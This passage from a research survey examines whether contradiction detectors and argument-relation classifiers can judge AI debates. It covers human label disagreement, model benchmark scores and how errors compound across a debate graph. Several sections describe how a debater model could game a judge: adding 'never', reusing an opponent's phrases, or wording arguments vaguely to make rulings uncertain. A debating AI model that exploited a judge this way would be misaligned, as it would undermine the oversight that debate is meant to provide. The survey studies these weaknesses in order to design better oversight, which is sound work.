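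Much of this disagreement involves contradiction. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) measured the correlations between votes for different labels across ChaosNLI. If annotators rarely confused two labels, the correlation should be strongly negative, because text pairs with many votes for one label would have few for the other. For contradiction and neutral, it was only −0.08 on SNLI, much weaker than for the other label combinations, and −0.37 on MultiNLI, where the difference was smaller. Annotators split their votes between these two labels more often than between any others.

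A judge could refuse to find a contradiction unless a large majority of readers would see one. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) treats a pair as having a single correct label if at least 80% of annotators choose it. The pair about the men at the bar would fail that test. But a debater could then avoid a ruling of contradiction with wording that just over a fifth of readers found compatible with the opponent's claim.

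### Why readers divide

Part of the disagreement is about whether two texts describe the same event, as with the two sinking boats. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found clusters of opinion about whether two different descriptions could fit one scene. For other pairs, people disagree about the meaning of a word. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters were divided over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and over whether "confess that" implies that what someone confesses is true.

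Readers also differ about implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. One ChaosNLI item pairs "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with the claim that some of them are very unhelpful. Annotators cast 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. A reader who takes "can be" to imply "but aren't always" has a reason to choose entailment, while one who takes the sentence as general praise has a reason to choose contradiction. A reader who sticks to the literal words will choose neutral.

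World knowledge is another source of disagreement, and annotators' explanations of their labels help to identify it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such explanations in two collections of MultiNLI pairs, LiveNLI (122 pairs) and VariErr (500 pairs). A trained annotator sorted more than 3,000 explanations into eight kinds, such as appeals to word meaning, background knowledge or the absence of information. A second annotator sorted 100 explanations from each collection, and the two annotators agreed with kappas of 0.83 and 0.79.

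In one pair, an author begins with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the second sentence says the hunches weren't realistic. Of eight annotators, four chose "neutral" and four "contradiction". Those who chose "neutral" pointed out that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. One who chose "contradiction" reasoned that someone writing about a subject probably knows enough about it to have sensible opinions. The two groups differed over how much a reader should assume, and both ways of reading are reasonable.

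Individual annotators had consistent habits. On the same VariErr pairs, one chose "neutral" 44% of the time and another nearly 60%. In LiveNLI, one annotator drew an inference from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. Hong and colleagues also found that annotators often chose the same label for different reasons, though those who gave the same kind of reason usually agreed on the label. They tracked only four people in each collection, too few to show how common each habit is. Still, in a debate with one judge, the outcome of an open pair could depend on that judge's habits.

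Logical vocabulary seems to matter much less. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only", which change the conclusions a sentence supports. "Some dogs bark" stays true if we replace "dogs" with "animals", but "No dogs bark" may not. If readers lose track of this, they should disagree more about sentences containing such words. A program found at least one such word in the second sentence of 555 of the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, and none in the other 2,558.

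Sentences with triggers attracted somewhat more disagreement. When Choi compared a random sentence from each group, the one with a trigger had higher entropy more often than lower entropy, by about 28 percentage points (Cliff's δ = −0.284 for no trigger versus trigger). But the groups overlapped heavily, and the type of trigger explained only 3–4% of the variation in entropy. A hand check also suggested that about 11% of the sentences in the trigger group didn't belong there. If those mistakes were concentrated among the most contested pairs, the true difference could be negligible.

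Choi also compared 498 pairs that had explanations and detected no difference between the groups in the rate of annotation errors or the kinds of reasons people gave. Asking debaters to avoid quantifiers and negations would therefore probably remove little of the disagreement.

Supplying the missing facts doesn't reliably remove disagreement either. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) took 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled "neutral" and asked five annotators to judge each second sentence twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph, which contains details the caption leaves out. Mean entropy, a measure of disagreement, went from 0.47 with the caption to 0.54 with the photograph, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85.

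The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. On captions, the average was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. The drop is modest, so a judge who feels fairly sure that two statements conflict can't infer that other readers would agree.

### Errors and real differences

Some minority labels are mistakes rather than legitimate readings. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors from human label variation. An error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction, while variation reflects real ambiguity or differences in judgment. Better training can reduce errors, but it can make annotators agree on an ambiguous text only by teaching them a convention.

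In the hunches example, one annotator probably made a mistake in choosing "contradiction", with the explanation "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Under the usual instructions, missing information is a reason for "neutral". Another annotator chose the same label but argued from what authors usually know, which is a defensible reading. The two judgments can be told apart only by their explanations.

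VariErr uses explanations in this way on a larger scale. After giving labels and reasons, the annotators took part in a second round that marked some of the labels as errors. In the part of the collection that Choi analysed, 333 pairs had received more than one label in the first round. The second round marked at least one label as an error on 117 of these pairs (35%) and none on the rest. This supports making a debate judge give reasons, since reasons expose some bad rulings, but on most contested pairs other readers would accept the reasons for more than one ruling.

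Xu and colleagues note that courts face the same difficulty. When judges disagree, they issue a binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissents. A panel of debate judges could do the same, so that a 56–44 split wouldn't look unanimous. The majority's reading would still decide who wins the debate.

### Finding what an attack denies

A judge who derives attacks from contradictions also has to say which part of the opposing argument is false if the objection is true. Mim, Inoue and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to do something similar in *LPAttack*. The annotators worked on short debates in which one side argued for a position, such as abolishing homework, and the other replied. They used a small set of relations to represent the reasoning on each side and the connection between the two.

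The "contradiction" relation marks an opposing premise. "Nullify" and "limit" mark the denial of a premise or of the conclusion, and every annotation had to include at least one of the two. Other relations mark agreement with a premise, or the judgment that one consideration outweighs another. Annotators could also tag a claim as negated or mitigated. The last column of this table is not part of the scheme.

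| Pattern | First side's premise | Reply | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The death penalty brutalizes society. | It is an antidote to brutality. | Only if each describes one effect among several |
| Negation | Without homework, students would study on their own initiative. | Without homework, students would hardly study on their own. | Not on a natural reading |
| Mitigation | Executions make executioners suffer. | Training and support can reduce their stress. | Yes |
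| Value judgment | Without homework, students would have more free time. | Without homework, more students wouldn't study at all. | Yes |

All four patterns were common. In every case the reply rejects the first side's conclusion, so a judge could find a contradiction by comparing conclusions alone. But the last two replies do not deny the opposing premise. They dispute how much it matters. Even the scheme's own example of contradiction is debatable, because the death penalty could make some people more brutal and others less. The two claims conflict only if they are about its overall effect.

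In Mim and colleagues' study, two expert annotators independently labelled 50 debates using LPAttack. Their kappa was 0.63 when each part of the annotation was compared separately, and 0.49 when the whole debate had to match. Both figures are lower than Cabrio and Villata's 0.74, but the tasks are too different for a strict comparison, since LPAttack gives annotators far more ways to disagree. Some mismatches arose because the annotators used different notations for the same idea, and others because they understood the debate differently.

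In one of these, the first side wanted to replace execution with life imprisonment so that criminals could be rehabilitated, and the other side replied that long sentences leave people unable to function in society. One annotator took the reply to mean that life imprisonment is bad, and the other took it to mean that abolishing the death penalty wouldn't lead to rehabilitation. After discussion, Mim and colleagues judged the first interpretation incorrect. They rejected one of the two interpretations in every such case. This is encouraging for a judge who has time to discuss the text, but the people discussing it here were colleagues who had no reason to defend a losing interpretation.

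### Annotators with nothing at stake

None of these annotators had a stake in whether two texts were judged contradictory. The ChaosNLI workers typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on a pair and were instructed to choose the best category if uncertain. They could be disqualified for giving wrong answers on pairs where earlier workers had almost all agreed, so they had a reason to read the texts as other people would. A debater has a reason to depart from the common reading when an unusual one would help its case.

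The writers also had different incentives from debating models. Many of the NLI sentences come from crowdworkers who were asked to write a clear example of a label. The people who wrote the Debatepedia arguments were trying to persuade someone, but no rule rewarded them for creating or avoiding a contradiction. We therefore can't use the proportion of open pairs in these collections to estimate what it would be if two trained systems chose their words in anticipation of a ruling.

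The agreement rates also cannot be applied to debate judges, who would hear each side argue for its preferred reading. Judges may agree more than annotators do for a good reason, such as one debater showing that the other's earlier statements rule out a reading. But they may also agree more because they all heard the same skilful argument for the wrong reading.

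## Benchmark tests of language models as contradiction detectors

A debate could use a program to decide whether arguments contradict each other. When nearly all human readers agree about a pair of short texts, the best language models now give the same answer more than 90% of the time. They match the majority less often when readers are divided, and they make many more mistakes when they have to find the conflict in a long text themselves.

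### How a program reaches a verdict

One kind of contradiction detector is a fine-tuned classifier, a language model that its developers have trained further on thousands of labelled pairs from collections such as SNLI. It takes both texts together and calculates a score for each label. A formula called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

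Here $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$ are the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Suppose they are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 for Alice's and Bob's premises about the curfew. The probabilities are then about 0.17, 0.47 and 0.35, and a classifier that picks the most probable label outputs "neutral".

The operator can instead set a threshold and flag every pair whose probability of contradiction exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would flag the curfew pair. Lowering the threshold catches more real contradictions but usually adds false alarms, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to penalize a debater for a conflict that isn't there or to miss a real one, which the texts don't determine. Whoever sets the threshold also decides many of the open pairs.

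The other kind of detector is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions (a prompt). Chan and colleagues told their models to answer "contradiction" if the second text is "most likely false given the premise". The words "most likely" serve as a threshold, but its exact position is unknown. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software picks a word, often with some randomness. Chan and colleagues allowed some randomness, so a borderline pair of texts could get different labels on different runs. Researchers can also use the probabilities directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared how likely each answer was to begin the model's reply.

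### Shortcuts in the training data

Early classifiers succeeded partly because of clues in how crowdworkers wrote the test pairs. For example, an easy way to contradict a caption about a boy in a large pool is to write "Nobody is in a pool". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that the phrase "nobody is" appeared only in pairs labelled "contradiction", so a classifier could learn to rely on the phrase without using the caption.

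*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) measured how well such clues predict the label by training programs on only the second text of each pair. On SNLI pairs, a simple word-counting program was 64% accurate and BERT, an early language model, was 72% accurate. Random guessing among the three labels would be about 33% accurate. The same programs scored 82% and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so replacing the crowdworkers with a language model made the clues more predictive.

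Some classifiers learned another shortcut, which was to tend to predict entailment when the second text reuses words from the first. Such a classifier would label "Sally sold a boat to John" as entailing "John sold a boat to Sally". Bob could exploit either shortcut in a debate, by adding "never" to an objection to make it register as a contradiction or by reusing Alice's phrases to hide one.

Better training has only partly reduced the reliance on these clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a classifier to give less weight to pairs that a program could label from the second text alone. The classifier's agreement with such a program fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Some agreement is unavoidable because the program's label is often right.

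The evidence about prompted models is more encouraging. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) took 279 pairs of mathematical statements and replaced the first statement in each with an unrelated truth. The four newer models in the test correctly labelled essentially all the altered pairs "neutral". If they had been guessing from the second statement alone, they would have kept calling many of the pairs contradictions. The result may not carry over to everyday prose, where the wording offers more clues to the right label.

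### Clear pairs and contested pairs

Chan and colleagues tested 13 models on the 1,599 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, each labeled by 100 people. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common human label. The models answered without writing out reasoning first. This table shows the accuracy of five of them, including Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | All pairs | At least 80% of annotators agree | At least 90% agree |
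|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.05% | 94.46% | 100.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71.86% | 93.08% | 98.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.29% | 92.39% | 98.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.17% | 91.70% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (the smallest tested) | 43.03% | 59.17% | 70.18% |

The high scores come from a small part of the collection. The percentages imply that about 289 pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, reached 80% agreement and that only 57 reached 90%. On the other 1,310 or so pairs, Gemma-4-31B matched the majority about 71% of the time. ChaosNLI contains unusually many hard pairs, so a less selective collection would have a larger share of clear ones.

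Disagreement among human annotators explains part of the gap. Nie and colleagues' second panel matched the first panel's majority on only 86% of the MultiNLI pairs it labelled, so a detector that gave the same answers as a new panel should score about 86% rather than 100%.

These accuracy figures combine all three labels. For contradiction alone, Chan and colleagues report that most annotators chose "contradiction" for 275 pairs, and that Gemma-4-31B did so for 195 of these, a recall of 71%. They don't report its precision. The annotators were also divided on these pairs. On average, 62% of them chose "contradiction", so one annotator picked at random would have had an expected recall of 62%.

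One of the 275 pairs concerns the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The first sentence says that social values inform it, and the second says that it is mostly concerned with medical inputs rather than social values. Of 100 annotators, 61 called this a contradiction. Chan and colleagues point out that both sentences are true if social values have some influence but medical inputs have much more. Two debaters arguing about psychiatry could easily produce this exchange, and a detector that gives only a label would not show that 39 annotators disagreed with the majority.

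In a debate, a current model can therefore probably replace a human reader on short, clear pairs. But debaters can choose wording that makes a pair contested, so the 94% figure applies best to debaters who aren't trying to exploit the detector.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help a model match the annotators' majority label. Chen and colleagues tested seven models. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all seven matched the majority more often on SNLI pairs, but five matched it less often on MultiNLI pairs. Reasoning usually brought the models' probabilities a little closer to the division among annotators.

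Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On MultiNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 65% when the models had read all but the last tenth of the text, which often states a conclusion. How closely a model's probabilities matched the division among annotators depended mainly on the model itself, and the reasoning text explained less than 9% of the variation.

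### Finding a conflict in longer texts

In all of these tests, someone had already chosen the two sentences to compare. Arguments are longer, and a conflict between them may depend on something neither side has stated. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls a conflict explicit if detecting it takes at most one inferential step, and implicit if it takes at least two steps across the texts. "The passport will arrive on 14 June" conflicts explicitly with "The passport will arrive on 9 June". The 14 June statement conflicts only implicitly with "The traveller will enter Bali on 10 June", because a reader has to add that visitors need a passport and that this traveller has no other.

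Four tests from 2025 and 2026 report precision and recall on material closer to this:

- *ConflictScore* (2026) tests whether models detect conflicting evidence on factual questions.
- Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, used documents of about 37 sentences, half of which contained one inconsistent sentence.
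- *LegalWiz* (2025) compares an NLI classifier, a prompted language model and a hybrid of the two on contradictions between legal passages.
- Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave models two whole texts, such as two peer reviews of the same paper, and asked for every pair of conflicting sentences.

| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConflictScore* | GPT-5.4-mini | 96.8% | 90.1% |
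| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| *LegalWiz* | NLI classifier | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| *LegalWiz* | prompted language model | 31.9% | 88.2% |
| *LegalWiz* | hybrid | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| Hossain and Karmaker | Gemma-4-31B | 48.9% | 54.5% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the detectors, but their low precision would matter in any debate. About five of every six contradictions that the legal NLI classifier reported were false alarms. Even GPT-5.4-mini, which did very well overall, wrongly found a conflict in 14% of the conflict-free cases from one of its five sources. Detectors were better at catching a legal document that contradicted itself, and the hybrid achieved 89.5% precision and recall on that task.

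Precision also depends on how common contradictions are. Half of Tan and colleagues' documents were inconsistent. If only one in ten had been, a detector with the same error rates would have had a precision below 25%. GPT-4o, now an old model, identified the inconsistent sentence in only about 56% of cases, and a judge needs to identify that sentence to explain a ruling.

Hossain and Karmaker tried to find out why Gemma-4-31B did so badly on whole texts. Its F1 was 87% when they gave it a single pair of sentences and asked whether the two conflicted, 75% when they gave it the relevant sentences from both texts and asked it to match them up, and 49% when they gave it the full texts. The texts average 33 sentences, so two texts form more than 1,000 possible sentence pairs, of which only about two conflict. Conflicting sentences also don't always resemble each other. A search program that looked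 for the sentence closest in meaning to a given one found the conflicting sentence only 37% of the time.

Language models produced most of the labels in this test, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with 83% of the conflicts. On 100 pairs of texts that a person had labelled from scratch, Gemma-4-31B did somewhat better, with a precision of 61% and a recall of 66%.

Judging a debate may be easier than the poor results on whole texts suggest, because the debaters can search for contradictions themselves. If Bob thinks Alice has contradicted herself, he can quote the two sentences, and the judge only has to decide whether they conflict. But he will choose the pair that looks worst for her and may leave out a sentence that reconciles them, so the judge still has to read the context.

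Quoting the sentences may not be enough when the conflict is implicit. *MAGIC* (2025) tests models on conflicts between documents that take several steps to detect. GPT-4o-mini checked whether sentences selected by another model contradicted each other. It agreed with human annotators in 75% of cases when OpenAI's o1 had selected the sentences, but in only 49% when Mixtral, an older model, had selected them. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

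### Confidence and repeated runs

A debate could send uncertain cases to a human panel if the detector's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercially available models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. The tasks were general, but if contradiction detection follows the same pattern, confidence scores will be least useful on the hard pairs, where they are most needed.

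It is also unclear what good calibration means for a contested pair. In the example about the men at the bar, 56 of 100 annotators chose "contradiction". A detector that gives this label with 56% confidence matches the share of annotators who chose it, but one that predicts the majority label of a large panel should be more confident.

Repeated runs can also identify borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a scoring model five times to judge whether answers met marking criteria. In one collection, the model changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of items, and only where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A prompted language model gave the same verdict in two runs on 71 of 82 items.

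Other evidence on stability also comes mostly from related tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to choose repeatedly between the same pairs of answers and found that their choices flipped about 14% of the time on average. The flips were concentrated in a minority of questions, and the choice never changed on roughly a third. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models could recognize when new information conflicted with a stored memory and made it outdated. Their overall accuracy varied little across five runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7%, but it stayed well below 60%. Even when a model's accuracy is stable, its rulings may not be, because it can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs each time.

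In *The Stability Trap* (2026), models checked whether texts followed instructions. More than 99% of their verdicts stayed the same across runs, but the evidence they cited often changed. This weakens the case for requiring a judge model to give reasons, because the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

A detector's verdict can also depend on the order of the texts. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but in *Math Natural Language Inference* about one in ten contradiction verdicts changed when the two statements were swapped. A debate system that ran such a detector in both directions and recorded the results in an ASPIC+ contrariness function would create one-way conflicts by accident. In the curfew example, a one-way conflict against Alice's premise was enough for Bob to win.

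### What debate arguments add

No single test combines the features that make debate arguments hard to compare. Chan and colleagues' texts are usually one or two sentences long. Hossain and Karmaker's texts are much longer, but each conflict is between two individual sentences, so their collection doesn't cover conflicts that emerge only when a reader combines several of Alice's sentences.

Debaters also hedge, and some test examples treat a hedged statement as contradicting a firmer one. Hossain and Karmaker's example of a conflict is an administration saying that a policy would reduce household costs and acknowledging that it "could increase costs for some households". Both statements are true if costs fall for most households and rise for a few. *RefusalBench* (2025) deliberately pairs a stated possibility with a stated certainty and counts the result as a contradiction. But a forecast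 that the temperature may reach 30°C isn't false just because the day turns out cooler. Models trained on such labels may penalize a debater for being honest about uncertainty.

Many debates depend on value claims, such as that safety matters more than convenience, but Chan and colleagues exclude conflicts of subjective opinion from their study. Peer reviews are closer to value claims because they judge a paper's quality, and Gemma-4-31B found conflicts in them about as well as in news articles. Hossain and Karmaker note that two reviews often make related but distinct criticisms, such as when one questions a paper's motivation and the other its clarity.

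Unstated premises are harder to test because the labels don't record which assumptions an annotator added. Given the ambulance objection to closing the old bridge, one annotator might assume that the case for closure relies on nobody being harmed and answer "contradiction", while another might add no assumption and answer "neutral". A detector can learn which answer is more common without learning whether the debater relied on the assumption.

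## Benchmark tests of classifiers that label attack and support

A debate could also use a program that labels one argument as supporting another, attacking it or doing neither. These argument relation classifiers do fairly well when they are given two connected arguments. They do much worse when they have to find the connections themselves, because most pairs of arguments are unconnected and attacks are usually the rarest label. Many of the arguments they label as attacks also don't contradict the other argument.

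### Finding a link and labelling it

A program that turns a transcript into a graph of attacks and supports has to split the text into arguments, find the connected pairs, and label each connection. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, combine the last two steps. Their "attack" label covers any text that "undermines, contradicts, or challenges" another. The order of the two arguments matters, so the system judges separately whether Bob's argument attacks Alice's and whether hers attacks his.

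A debate with n arguments has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so doubling the number of arguments roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Researchers therefore skip pairs that seem unlikely to be connected. Baba and Chudziak compare only texts from the same paragraph, and the method in *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) can limit comparisons to nearby sections of a document. Either shortcut would be risky in a debate, where a debater's closing statement may contradict their opening one.

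*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies the main conclusion, asks a language model which other statements support or attack it, and repeats the question for each statement it finds, instead of listing pairs of statements. On abstracts of medical trials, its F1 for finding links was 52% when the researchers supplied the correct division into arguments and 21% when the system had to divide the text itself. On student essays, which are longer, the scores were 23% and 0.4%.

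Strict scoring explains part of those drops, because an argument counted as found only if its boundaries matched the annotators' exactly. But the system did badly on the essays even with the right boundaries. In a debate, the speakers' turns already mark some of the boundaries, though a single turn can contain several arguments.

### From edit distance to language models

In 2012 and 2013, Cabrio and Villata built early classifiers from an existing entailment system called EDITS, treating support as a form of entailment and attack as a form of contradiction. EDITS measured the distance between two texts, roughly how much one would have to change to become the other. Distance is a poor guide to contradiction because adding one word can reverse a claim, as in "The curfew reduced crime" and "The curfew never reduced crime", while two sentences that make the same point may share no words. Gorur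 and colleagues report that in 2017 a system by Hou and Jochim outperformed EDITS on the Debatepedia arguments, with an F1 of 65%.

In 2024, Gorur and colleagues tested early open language models on ten collections of arguments. They showed each model four labelled examples and then a new pair of arguments to label as support or attack. The best model, Llama 2 70B, had an average F1 of 84% for support and 66% for attack. They also used the older method of fine-tuning a smaller model, RoBERTa. The best version scored 74% for support and 61% for attack, so Llama 2's advantage was larger on support.

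Its attack score also varied from 52% to 95% between collections, so a single average is weak evidence of how it would do on a new debate. There was no "neither" label, so the tests didn't measure whether the models could tell if two arguments were connected.

### Scores from 2026

Pietroń and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.2 on two collections. Sentences in the first are labeled as for a position on a topic such as nuclear energy, against it, or not an argument. The second draws on debate websites and has only the labels "for" and "against". GPT-5.2 was 78.0% accurate on the first and 91.9% accurate on the second. The collections differ in other ways, but the errors also suggest that the third label causes much of the difficulty, since the models' most common mistake on the first collection was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that a prompt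 about arguments leads models to look for them where there are none.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The researchers wrote four versions of the same instructions, and a vote among the four answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the first collection to 80.4%.

This test measures stance, or whether a sentence is for or against a given position, not whether two debaters' arguments attack each other. "The curfew reduced crime" favours the curfew and "The curfew cost bars most of their income" counts against it, but neither responds to the other. If a program treated opposite stances as an attack, it would report one between nearly every argument of Alice's and every one of Bob's.

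In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) used material closer to debate, collecting 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Two coders with expertise in EU politics labelled each pair as attack, support or neither, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two coders agreed on 76.6% of pairs, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.54. Cabrio and Villata's annotators reached a kappa of 0.74, but only on pairs that they already agreed were connected. Deciding whether two arguments are connected seems to be hard for people too.

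Given only written definitions of the labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final label on 74% of the pairs, with an F1 of 0.78. The coders agreed with each other at a similar rate. Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on eight collections of labelled arguments, matched the final label on only 21% of the pairs, worse than random guessing among three labels.

Cakar and Kristensson found the opposite ranking. On about 290 short argumentative texts, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 81% after fine-tuning and 71% with only five examples in its prompt. The rankings probably differ because they trained and tested on the same collection, while Llama had never seen labelled pairs from the European Parliament. A debate would also be new material, so the parliamentary result is probably the better guide. But Llama 3.1 8B was also far smaller than the best models in the parliamentary test,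 so that result doesn't show that fine-tuning is always a mistake.

This table gives F1 scores for each label in the studies that break them down.

| Classifier | Study | Support | Attack | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | Gorur and colleagues | 84% | 66% | label not used |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | Cakar and Kristensson | 81% | 80% | 83% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | Cakar and Kristensson | 83% | 78% | 78% |
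| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | Baba and Chudziak | 64% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 models, debating uncertain pairs | Baba and Chudziak | 63% | 43% | 70% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Baba and Chudziak | 61% | 17% | 79% |

### Why rare attacks lower the score

Much of the gap between an attack score of 80% in one study and 43% in another could come from how common attacks were, rather than from a difference in skill. Cakar and Kristensson chose how many unconnected pairs to include, and attacks made up 49 of their 434 test pairs, or 11%. Baba and Chudziak used every pair within a paragraph of their student essays, and attacks made up only 42 of 2,407, or less than 2%.

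The precision and recall that Cakar and Kristensson report for GPT-4.1 imply that it found 41 of the 49 attacks and raised 13 false alarms among the other 385 pairs. A classifier with the same error rates on the essays would find about 35 of the 42 attacks but raise about 80 false alarms among the other 2,365 pairs. Its precision would be 31% and its F1 about 45%, close to the 43% that Baba and Chudziak's system achieved. The essays may also be harder to classify, but the scores alone don't establish that.

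Scores that combine all the labels can hide this problem. In Baba and Chudziak's study, RoBERTa-large had the highest weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label in proportion to how common the label is. It scored well because it recognized unconnected pairs, but it was much worse at recognizing attacks than any of the prompted models. It had only 160 attacks to learn from. The test set contained only 42 attacks, so a few different predictions would noticeably change the attack scores.

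### Letting models debate the label

Baba and Chudziak's best system uses a small debate to decide how two arguments are related. Gemini 2.5 Flash first estimates the probability of each label. If the most likely label is probable enough, the system accepts it. Otherwise, two copies of the same model each argue for one of the two most likely labels over two rounds, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as judge and picks one. The judge is instructed to penalize any claimed link that has no basis in the text, and to answer "none" if neither side makes a good case.

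With the threshold at 70%, the system sent 332 pairs to debate, 14% of the total. Debate corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong. When the researchers sent every pair to debate, it corrected 249 labels and made 236 correct ones wrong, and F1 for attack fell from 43% to 38%. Baba and Chudziak suggest that, on pairs where the first model was already confident and usually right, one debater could still build a plausible case for the wrong label and mislead the judge.

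Selective debate achieved a macro F1 of 58.5%, slightly above the 57.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. They also chose the threshold by comparing results on the same test pairs, which inflates the final score.

The harm from debating every pair is more relevant to AI debate. If debaters can contest any ruling about whether two arguments conflict, they may overturn nearly as many correct rulings as incorrect ones. Limiting appeals to uncertain rulings would help, but a debater could then word an argument vaguely to make the first ruling uncertain.

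### Attacks on a speaker's own arguments

Some errors are visible without any human labels. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, wrote ten short debates, each with about ten arguments, and had a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, look for attacks and supports in two ways. In the first, they simply prompted the model for an answer. In the second, they looked at the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "Attack", "Support" and "Unrelated". The scoring method records an attack only if

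$$p_{\text{attack}} > p_{\text{support}} + p_{\text{unrelated}},$$

which means that the model must give "Attack" a probability above one half. The rule for support is the same.

Of the attacks that the model found by prompting, 17.75% were on arguments by the same speaker, compared with 7.17% for the scoring method. In one debate, Arthur opposes a carbon tax. He says that "we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality" for people in Birmingham, and then that a carbon tax increases costs for households and firms. The second statement makes the concern in the first more specific, but the prompted model labelled it an attack. It also labelled his remark about economic reality as support for his opponent's claim that the tax reduces emissions.

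Alfano and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's reliance on surface wording. Both of Arthur's statements are about economic hardship and sound critical, so a model that associates critical language with disagreement may label them an attack even though both criticize the tax. In a debate between opponents, this association would often produce the right label, because people tend to sound critical when they attack each other. The model would then score well on those pairs without comparing what the two arguments claim. Pairs by one speaker reveal the problem because the statements can still sound critical but usually don't disagree.

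Still, when a classifier labels a speaker as attacking their own argument, the label is not always a mistake, because people sometimes contradict themselves. Alfano and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, so the percentages measure how often a suspicious pattern occurs, not how many labels were wrong.

The lower figure for scoring also has two possible explanations. The scoring prompt names both speakers, so the model may have compared the arguments more carefully, or it may have ruled out attacks between arguments by the same speaker. A detector that ruled out such attacks would have an excellent same-speaker figure but miss every self-contradiction. Swapping the names while leaving the arguments unchanged would help to distinguish the explanations, since a model that relies on content should give the same labels.

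The scoring method also labelled most pairs as connected, 46% as attacks and 35% as supports. It left only about a fifth unconnected, whereas annotators left about two thirds of the pairs in Baba and Chudziak's essays unconnected. A short debate probably has denser connections than an essay, but the gap is large and fits Pietroń and colleagues' finding that models identify arguments in neutral text.

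### How errors add up over a whole debate

An error rate that looks low for a single pair can ruin the graph of a whole debate. Suppose a debate contains 20 arguments, which make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and 10 of those pairs truly conflict. A classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the pairs that don't conflict:

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ true attacks}, \qquad 180 \times 0.05 = 9 \text{ false attacks}.$$

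Half of the attacks in the graph are false, although the classifier labelled about 95% of the pairs correctly. A 5% error rate is close to what GPT-4.1 achieved in Cakar and Kristensson's test, where its false alarm rate was about 3.4% and its recall was 84%. At those rates, the graph of the same debate would contain about 8 true attacks and 6 false ones.

Longer debates make the problem worse, because unconnected pairs usually multiply faster than real conflicts. A debate that grows to 40 arguments has 780 pairs. If the number of real conflicts doubles to 20, the original classifier correctly labels 18 of them as attacks and wrongly labels 38 other pairs as attacks.

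False attacks also affect many arguments. In the 20-argument debate, each argument belongs to 19 pairs. If errors are independent, an argument that conflicts with nothing has a 1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62% chance of appearing in at least one false attack. Under Dung's cautious standard, one false conflict can remove two sound arguments, just as mutual attack removed both arguments about Nixon.

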